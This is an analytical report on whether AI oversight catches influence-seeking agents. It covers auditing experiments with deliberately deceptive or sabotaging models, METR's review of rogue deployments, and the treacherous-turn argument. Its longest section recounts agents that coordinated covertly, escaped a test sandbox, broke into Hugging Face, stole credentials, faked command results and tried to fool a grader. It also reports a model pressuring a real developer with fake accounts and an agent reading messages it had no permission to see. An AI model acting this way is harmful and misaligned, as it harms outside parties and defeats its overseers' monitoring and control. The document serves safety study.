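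A model's guess about the test's purpose seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised the test. When it correctly guessed that the aim was to see whether it respected warnings, it respected them 61% of the time. That fell to 23% when it guessed that the aim was to see whether it could resist malicious instructions planted in its material, presumably because it took the warning for a trick. The tests matched real sessions only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was of some help in ranking them.

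This is mildly reassuring about confused models, which may look worse in tests than they are, but less so about a system that seeks influence and understands that it must pass the tests to be deployed. Such a system would have a reason to work out what the auditors wanted, and the 61% and 23% figures suggest that guessing correctly improves the score.

In July 2026, a model's belief that it was in a simulation led it to target someone outside the test. During a UK AISI security test, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.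 It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model has concluded that the scenario isn't real. This seems right, since a model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can do real damage. A bad test result therefore deserves more weight than a good one. Good results are hard to interpret even for the people with the best access. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or greater test awareness.

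### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can test auditors by giving them a model with a known fault and seeing whether they find it. Anthropic researchers did this in 2025, as Marks and colleagues describe in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automated graders that stand in for human preferences during training. The model included features that it predicted would raise its score, even when they made the answer worse. The researchers then trained it to conceal this objective when questioned. Building the model took several months, one of them said in VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

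Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and samples of its training data found the objective. The fourth team failed to find it, and could only question the model and read its answers.

The extra access mattered because the model had learned not to reveal its objective. A team with the weights could look for traces of the objective inside the network, and a team with the training data could search for the documents that had taught the model about the graders' errors. The fourth team had to rely mostly on the model's responses. Because only one team had such limited access, the experiment can't separate the effect of access from differences in skill.

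The experiment may also make auditing look easier than it would be in practice. The researchers planted the objective by training the model on relevant documents, so the data contained evidence of it. If influence-seeking emerged in the way Christiano fears, as a by-product of rewarding good work, the training data might contain no document describing it. The teams also knew they were looking for something. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a copy of the faulty model that anyone can use to test auditing methods.

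A second Anthropic experiment resembled the company's routine audits more closely. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A human researcher who judges models in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to assess these five, and classified them all correctly.

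Some of the saboteurs misbehaved flagrantly in less than 1% of their responses on one set of ordinary coding tasks, so detecting them shows what a deliberate search can add to random sampling. But the automated auditor identified only one of the three by itself. It found clear evidence against the other two, including written statements that they intended to sabotage the company, but that evidence did not show up in the overall summary or the average scores, partly because even the harmless models misbehaved erratically. The human caught those two saboteurs by reading the most suspicious transcripts.

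This bears on Christiano's argument that human overseers will need automated help. Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help assess new ones, and in this experiment the helper collected the evidence but failed to recognise its importance. Treutlein and colleagues think it would have succeeded without human help if the background behaviour had been as good as that of Anthropic's released models. But human readers may not keep up as companies produce more models and each audit has more to cover, a risk that *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes.

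The three saboteurs had no training in concealment, and the researchers say that models able to recognise an audit might have escaped detection. Their result suggests that an audit would probably catch a model openly trying to do harm. The 2025 result extends this to one kind of concealed objective, if auditors have good access. Neither experiment tested a model that behaves well throughout its audit so that it will be deployed.

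### METR's review of four companies

An audit of one model before its release can miss what happens earlier, when the developer's own staff use it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, therefore assessed companies rather than individual models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR also examined 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests.

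METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

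For early 2026, this is good evidence that a company could remove a rogue deployment once it was looking for one, but weaker evidence that anyone would start looking, because an active investigation usually begins after someone has become suspicious. METR found that real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. One of its researchers, playing the part of an AI model inside Anthropic, got past the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. METR therefore thought the models of the time would find it very hard to evade monitors. That judgement depends on models continuing to reason in writing that monitors can read.

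METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, however, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

An agent that takes extra access to finish a job is seeking influence in a small way, but it has no evident reason to keep the access afterwards. People who expect oversight to work can fairly say that the dangerous motive was missing from dozens of incidents. People who worry about late detection would expect that, because discovered incidents wouldn't include a long-term scheme that had stayed hidden. METR's tests make such undetected schemes less likely for early 2026, because the agents were markedly weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating opponents than at engineering.

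These findings apply to models from before the summer. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

### Access and independence

METR disclosed that any company in its review could have withdrawn without the public knowing, up until the company approved the release of its information. Companies could also remove non-public details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it said the need for good working relationships had influenced its choices. But the companies could not veto the report, which METR considered an improvement on earlier arrangements.

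In October 2026, Anthropic went further and gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the withheld information. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of Anthropic's risk report, needs approval before it publishes.

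Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company lets outsiders examine its safety evidence and publish their conclusions because it can't publish all of that evidence itself. Some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Evaluators should also hold no equity in the company they assess. But as CNA notes, Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who assesses them.

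OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how they divide the work:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and check whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.
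- Transluce, another nonprofit, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse models while they are training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo's part comes closest to a search for influence-seeking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The pilot covers training and internal use as well as formal tests, so Apollo may be able to compare how a model behaves when it suspects a test and when it doesn't.

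Transluce works with OpenAI under tighter terms than METR has at Anthropic. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that is "not comparable" to employee-like access. Transluce's staff can see the raw reasoning of a handful of models and many transcripts from earlier training and tests, but OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. OpenAI may also ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public could therefore miss results about OpenAI's most capable model if OpenAI hasn't released it. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has formal authority over the company, will receive the full findings.

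In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access after details emerged of an attack by the company's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face, which METR investigated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors and its decision to act voluntarily, but concluded that the arrangements fell short of Altman's promise. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

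For detecting influence-seeking, the limits on assessors talking to staff may matter as much as the limits on their seeing models. An assessor would be most likely to learn from internal messages and casual conversations that engineers had stopped checking an agent's code.

Embedded assessors could reduce shared blind spots because they bring different methods and don't answer to the managers who want to release a product. Transluce's access wasn't due to begin until early December 2026, so it is too soon to judge what these pilots will find.

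### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled a major release because of its own tests. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, but said on 28 September that the model had failed to meet its safety and alignment standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it went beyond its authorised task without checking back for instructions.

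The case supports the normal-technology view. The faults were close to influence-seeking, since an agent that exceeds its authority and misreports its actions is hard to keep within limits. The tests found them before release, and OpenAI acted on the results even though the model had improved in other respects. It was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Jain described the decision as a trade-off, and OpenAI chose the safer option at some commercial cost.

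But OpenAI both set the standard and decided whether the model had met it. Worse results on one safety measure also don't necessarily prevent a release. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model that OpenAI did release, was more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in UK AISI's simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

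OpenAI's tests also caught a model misbehaving. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and its published tests check whether it circumvents restrictions, exceeds its permissions or misleads users. Good results would not settle Christiano's question of whether a model has learned to behave or only to avoid detection.

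## Whether gradual deployment would expose it

Customers put an AI agent into situations that no auditor thought to build. If they start it on small jobs, many of its faults should come to light while mistakes are still cheap. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute uses this to argue that a dangerous system would not get far:

1. Organisations give a system consequential powers only after it has worked reliably in less critical jobs.
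2. A system that misreads its goals will misbehave in those less critical jobs.
3. People will notice the misbehaviour and stop the system.

If all three are true, a system that misreads its goals will never receive consequential powers.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this argument in response to a famous thought experiment in which an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. They instead imagine a robot sent to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or try to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they considered letting it run a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor say this early correction is to be expected, because organisations generally adopt technology gradually.

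### Faults that wait for higher stakes

The robot's fault appears whether the stakes are low or high. A machine too literal to stop at a red light would also be too literal in a factory, so a low-stakes errand reveals a fault that could do serious damage elsewhere. Gradual deployment should expose most faults of this kind.

An agent might behave well until it controls a company's only payroll account. In its first job, sorting expense claims, it has nothing worth taking, so more trials at the same stakes can't distinguish it from a harmless agent. Those trials also wouldn't expose Christiano's influence-seeker, which does good work to get a bigger job.

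Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of new agents are sound, 19% have an ordinary fault that each stage of deployment has a 50% chance of exposing, and 1% will misbehave only when the stakes are high. Among the agents that get through five low-stakes stages, fewer than 1% have an ordinary fault. But about 1.2% will misbehave when the stakes are high, slightly more than at the start, because the trials removed only agents with ordinary faults. Five more such stages would nearly eliminate the ordinary faults and leave the other share at about 1.2%.

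This objection goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an extract from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagined AI spreading gradually through transport, industry and the military, with occasional accidents, such as a driverless truck crashing into oncoming traffic or a drone firing at civilians. In his scenario, investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, engineers build smarter machines, and accidents become rarer. People conclude, on good statistical evidence, that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a sandbox, find it cooperative and let it out. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating and pursues its own goals without warning, which Bostrom called the "treacherous turn".

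In this story, people notice misbehaviour and correct it, and the system must pass a careful trial before release. But each success strengthens their trust in a pattern that fails once a system becomes capable enough.

One of Bostrom's examples of a treacherous turn involves no deceit at first. An AI has the goal of making its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by giving helpful answers and earning money. Later it becomes capable enough to realize that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully. Until then it has no hidden plan, so even a perfect lie detector would find no deception.

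The second premise therefore holds for systems whose faults show up in small jobs, but not for systems whose harmful options become available only later.

### Whether a system could wait

A system with something to hide may find it difficult to wait for the right time to act. An agent may work in thousands of separate sessions, and it would have to judge in each one whether that time had come. A single misjudgement could expose it. Mythos 5 made a related mistake when it took a real software developer for a simulated one.

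This reply assumes that holding back takes constant, difficult judgement, which isn't always true. Someone who would steal only if left alone with an open safe doesn't have to resist temptation on other days. The payroll agent could likewise behave well for years without effort.

Influence-seeking is also harder to hide when many agents are in use. If 500 companies each had an agent with an independent 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is over 99%. Some companies would be running older or cheaper models, which should be the first to reveal it. One exposure could lead all 500 companies to check their agents.

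The calculation assumes that the agents slip independently. But many agents run on the same underlying models (Stein, 2026, *How are AI agents used?*), so a fault in one popular model reaches every agent built on it. If all 500 agents are waiting for a condition that no company has yet created, none of them will slip. The older models will give a warning only if they share the newer models' tendency, and someone has to tell the other companies about a slip before they can benefit.

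A third reply is that clumsy attempts at deception should come before skilled ones. The online reference entry *Treacherous Turn* contrasts Bostrom's scenario with a "sordid stumble", in which an AI reveals its unwanted goals before it can hide them. The entry says the outcome depends partly on how common deception is and on whether it is easier to train systems to be capable than to share human goals. It also suggests that a stumble might not come first, because many tasks reward general capability while few reward having exactly the same goals as a human, so a system's skill might grow quickly while its goals stayed wrong.

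This reply depends on AI systems seeking influence before they are skilled at concealing it. METR found that agents in early 2026 were much worse at stealth than at engineering, which suggests that there was still time for clumsy attempts. But engineers also have to learn the right lesson from those attempts. In Bostrom's story, people attributed each accident to a lack of intelligence and built something smarter. He also suggested that an AI might deliberately malfunction in a way that led the engineers who examined it to trust its successor. That would take remarkable foresight, but engineers can also learn the wrong lesson without being deceived. For example, they might close a spare administrator account without investigating why the agent had made it.

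### Tracing harm to its source

Two of Narayanan and Kapoor's own cases show how real use can expose faults that testing missed. Epic's sepsis tool, which did so badly in hospitals, had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors prescribe antibiotics to treat sepsis, so this information revealed the answer. In real use the tool had to predict sepsis without that clue, and it also overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

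Early users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as "Sydney", found that it behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected people to exchange more than a few messages with it.

Sydney's fault depended on the situation, as the payroll agent's would, but any user could start a long conversation and see the result, and the stakes were low. Hospitals were already using the sepsis tool on patients, a critical job, when its failures came to light. In both cases, the evidence was plain once somebody looked. An influence-seeking agent, by contrast, might produce excellent work and no false alarms.

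How quickly people respond also depends on whether they can trace harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast social media with transport, where a self-driving car crash can be traced to a product failure relatively easily and hurts the company's reputation immediately. Cruise deployed its cars more aggressively than Waymo and had worse safety results. It then lost its licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a big part of why it fell behind. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards. In the early decades of the car, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

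Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media products cause. In a Persuasion interview with Mounk, Narayanan said that researchers and policymakers took well over a decade to catch up with its effects.

Meta has faced both quick and slow responses to its products. On 7 July 2026 it launched Muse Image, an image generator that could draw on people's public posts. Users and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA objected, and three days later Meta announced that it was discontinuing the feature, according to CMS's *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026). By contrast, lawsuits over teenage addiction to social media led to a settlement of up to $18 billion and changes to Meta's platforms only long after teenagers had begun using them, according to Business Today's *Meta launches Muse AI*.

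An agent that transfers a company's money to its own account would resemble the car crash. An agent whose summaries gradually become the only thing managers read before a decision would be more like social media, because no one could point to the day when something went wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor's third premise is much more likely to hold for the first agent than for the second.

### How gradual deployment has been

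Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in an April 2025 essay that they had seen no examples of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, even without regulation. They had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, for example by predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. But they acknowledged that very rapid adoption could prevent regulators from intervening in time, and called the adoption rate a key metric to track.

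Stein, a researcher at UK AISI, tracked the deployment of AI agents by counting the tools that developers publish for them. A tool is a function that lets an agent do one thing, such as search a database, edit a file or send a payment. He collected 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Over that period, tools that change something, rather than only read or analyse it, grew from 27% to 65% of tool use.

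Agents also became able to take a wider range of actions. The UK AI Security Institute's research summary, *How are AI Agents used?*, reports that general-purpose tools, such as those that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. The number of tool packages that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

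Other findings support the first premise. About 90% of downloads were for software development and other computing work, and most of the tools that take action served occupations with medium stakes. Stein also cites a survey in which 68% of those deploying agents restricted them, typically to no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

Downloads are an imperfect measure of use, as Stein acknowledges, and may mostly show what developers are trying out. The measure of stakes is also indirect, because it comes from a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer. It therefore rates the occupation a tool serves rather than what the tool can do. The figures also can't show how closely people supervise an agent. The same coding agent can stop for approval or carry out many steps from one instruction, depending on its settings.

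The premise also depends on organisations deciding when to extend an agent's powers. In December 2024 someone published an unofficial tool that connected agents to Google Calendar. According to Stein, Anthropic added its own version in April 2025 and OpenAI did so in August. Calendar access is fairly harmless, but the example shows that individual users can give an agent new access months before its developer offers it.

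Meta's personal agent, Muse, reached the public much faster than the normal-technology view might suggest. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced it in September as an agent that could send emails, book travel and negotiate on a person's behalf. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that it had more than four million users by early October. A Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, reported that it had passed ten million downloads by November. Downloads include people who only tried the agent, though, and by Meta's figures only about a quarter of account holders used Muse each day.

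Muse starts with limited freedom. A second agent, Sentinel, checks whatever Muse sends to the internet. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that every purchase needs the user's approval, but that users can let Muse carry out some other tasks without asking each time. One reason for this design is that people who have to approve every small step may begin to approve without looking, as Meta executives acknowledged in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor make the same criticism of systems in which a person reviews every action. Users may therefore give an agent more freedom because supervising it is tedious, rather than because it has proved reliable.

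The Reuters investigation in The Straits Times drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by Muse. One employee was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had not knowingly given it access to. A colleague found that Muse's default settings on Android let it read notifications, which can include message text.

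In tests with staff from Signal and the nonprofit AI Now Institute, Reuters then asked Muse to read Signal messages. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse bypassed Meta's tool for connecting apps and used permissions from its initial set-up. Meta called the examples isolated incidents and said Muse can reach other apps only with explicit permission.

Muse was using broad permissions to do what it was asked, and nothing in the tests suggests that it was seeking access for later use. The episode is mixed evidence for gradual deployment. Employees and journalists found the problem within about two months, and Apple soon restricted the features that Muse had used on its laptops, but millions of people had already installed the agent. According to Reuters' *Meta Plans Personalized Agentic AI Assistants for Users* (2026), Meta staff were also testing the company's planned assistant by June.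 The problem was still there after the launch.

Legal oversight doesn't necessarily tighten as an agent gains access, either. New York's RAISE Act, passed in 2026, covers models based on how much money and computing power went into training them. An agent could therefore gain control of a bank account without getting closer to the legal threshold. Matias and Zhang argue that the law should also consider how independently an agent works, where people use it and which tools it has.

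Deployment also begins before public release, when developers use new models internally. A model that helps their engineers may work on the code that trains or monitors its successors. This may be among the most consequential work the model ever does, and it happens before any customer has tried the model on a small job. A developer can still start with minor internal tasks, but outsiders usually can't tell whether it did. OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company's systems in the summer of 2026 during one of OpenAI's own security evaluations, which no customers were observing.

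## What monitoring caught in 2026, and how late

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can attack flaws in software. OpenAI had left out some of its products' safeguards to measure the most the models could do. The agents were still supposed to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for one another in an internal service for installing software, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for ways to cheat on the test.

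In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The three investigators worked on behalf of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits.

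OpenAI published its own technical report in August, with a timeline accurate to the minute. Few other cases show in such detail the five steps from an act to a response: the act must be recorded, noticed, understood, reported and acted on.

### Sixty-eight days to an alert

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first message |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file | 0 |
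| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and sees disallowed internet access | 14 |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert find the message board but let the test continue | 46 |
| 5 July | Responders investigate an outage that began on 4 July and treat it as a security problem | 54 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 60 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing its source | 65 |
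| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | 68 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 69 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly | 70 |

The detection lag was 69 days, counting to the day after the alert, when OpenAI's staff first understood what they had found. The lag would be 73 days if counted from 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet.

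Almost none of this delay came from recording, because OpenAI's systems stored the agents' messages and written reasoning as the agents worked. The company later used these records to date the first message to 17:06 UTC. It took about two weeks for anyone to notice, and another 55 days, about four fifths of the total, for OpenAI to understand what its agents had done.

Staff had several chances to understand what was happening sooner. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Staff may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working, since agents taking a hacking test might be expected to scan a network.

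A week later, the agents overloaded the software service with traffic, and it failed. Responders found an unauthorised account and evidence that the agents had gained administrator-level control. The responders took the service offline, removed the exposed credentials, told the software's maker about the flaw and rebuilt the service. OpenAI let the tests resume on 7 July. The rebuild had wiped the message board, but by the end of the next day the agents had set up another and were back on the internet.

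According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders of this response didn't know about the message board or recognise why it mattered that agents were communicating. Yet a team had seen the board in May, and other responders had found it eight days earlier. Some of the 55 days therefore reflects a failure of reporting as well as understanding. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened, and that novel behaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security engineer who finds an intruder's account will naturally close it and repair the flaw, but it takes a different specialist to ask why agents that were supposed to be working separately had begun to cooperate.

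### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face was much quicker. The agents first ran their own commands on its servers on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face had locked them out by 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a system that uses language models to separate real warnings from routine entries in its security records. The company could tell that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose it was. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

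On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack on Hugging Face had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned only afterwards that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The alert two days later came from a monitoring tool that picked up unusual activity by accounts connected with the internal software service. By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network, and the alert did not concern the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* reports that they connected the two incidents when they heard that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the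 name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

OpenAI's monitoring never caught the attack on Hugging Face directly. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the server, or not at all. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds that European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the attack.

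### How long it took to stop the agents

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. The delay gave the agents a chance to use those credentials to interfere with monitoring, though OpenAI doesn't report that they did.

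By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked new runs of the test. On 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. It then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. Removing the models took ten days, even though no customer depended on them and few OpenAI staff used them.

The agents never came close to entrenchment, and OpenAI was willing to accept substantial delays to regain control. It paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August. But the response came too late for Hugging Face, where the agents had already run their own code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

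### Whether the agents were seeking influence

The agents collected credentials, administrator accounts and internet access that their task didn't require, so their behaviour was influence-seeking in the broad sense. In its cleanup on 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. But the agents seem to have collected this access mainly to pass a test.

Many of the agents had a task they couldn't solve as intended. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Within hours of setting up the main board in July, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers by cheating. However, they had read the published ExploitGym paper and believed a grader would check how they had found the answers. Much of what followed, including the attack on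 Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about this grader and fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first day.

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In 97 cases, the reasoning showed an interest in getting information about the grader or access to it, and in 66 it showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The categories overlap. The investigators used AI tools to sort the cases and had no time to check the results closely.

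The 66 agents matter for Christiano's argument because he expected influence to be useful for many different goals. An agent trying to pass a test can have the same reason to seek passwords as an agent with longer-term plans. OpenAI also found that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and pursued whatever access might help the group. Some of that access outlasted the agents that had gained it. On 19 July, agents running on a different research model regained administrator control using keys that earlier agents had left behind. Lasting access like this can make a system harder to remove even if nobody planned it.

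The agents cooperated impressively at times. One agent, whose own task was impossible, passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which then directed work by hundreds of others. Some agents ruined their own chances of passing so that the rest could learn from the attempt. But they also overwrote one another's work, ignored requests to pause and impersonated each other by accident. One proposed a risky action and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the leading coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment, and activity then fell sharply. The investigators couldn't establish why the agents stopped.

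The agents made little effort to hide from people. Most of their attempts at concealment targeted an imagined grader or automated security checks, and their written reasoning often described plainly what they were doing. A malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description was among the worst examples of deceiving humans that the investigators found. Some agents refused to join the attack, but a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that even considered alerting a human, and none did so.

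This should have been a fairly easy case to detect. The agents were noisy and disorganised, and they wrote down their intentions where staff could have read them. A careful influence-seeker would probably go unnoticed for longer than 69 days, though this case is a poor guide to how much longer.

### Investigators who needed AI to read the evidence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they would examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. This scope left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked.

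Outsiders have checked much of what the agents did in July, but not who at OpenAI noticed what, or when. The measured detection lag therefore depends on OpenAI's own account. That account is unflattering to the company, which is some reason to believe it.

The volume of evidence was also a difficulty. OpenAI provided about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens. Even if every transcript were only that long, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time work to read them all.

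The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of the AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third failed to make clear that the malicious code change was deceptive. Another AI analyst, asked to review that case, suggested that the earlier account might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

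Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They checked excerpts by hand where they could and traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them. They said the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. This is close to Christiano's prediction that human overseers would rely on automated helpers that may share the faults of the systems under investigation.

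Using a model from another developer might reduce that risk. Hugging Face did so for a different reason. When it tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI's investigators ran into similar filters, which OpenAI lifted for them. An outside investigator can't always count on the company under investigation to do the same.

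The records were not entirely reliable. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked the results of some of their own commands. The investigators found small, obvious experiments but couldn't rule out subtler fakes. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different records or runs. If agents became better at faking results, the recording step, which worked well in this case, could become a weak point too.

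### The British tests in July

On 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, agents in a British government test began acting against real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise involving seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and it used fake accounts to push malicious code on a software developer. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The institute found no resulting harm.

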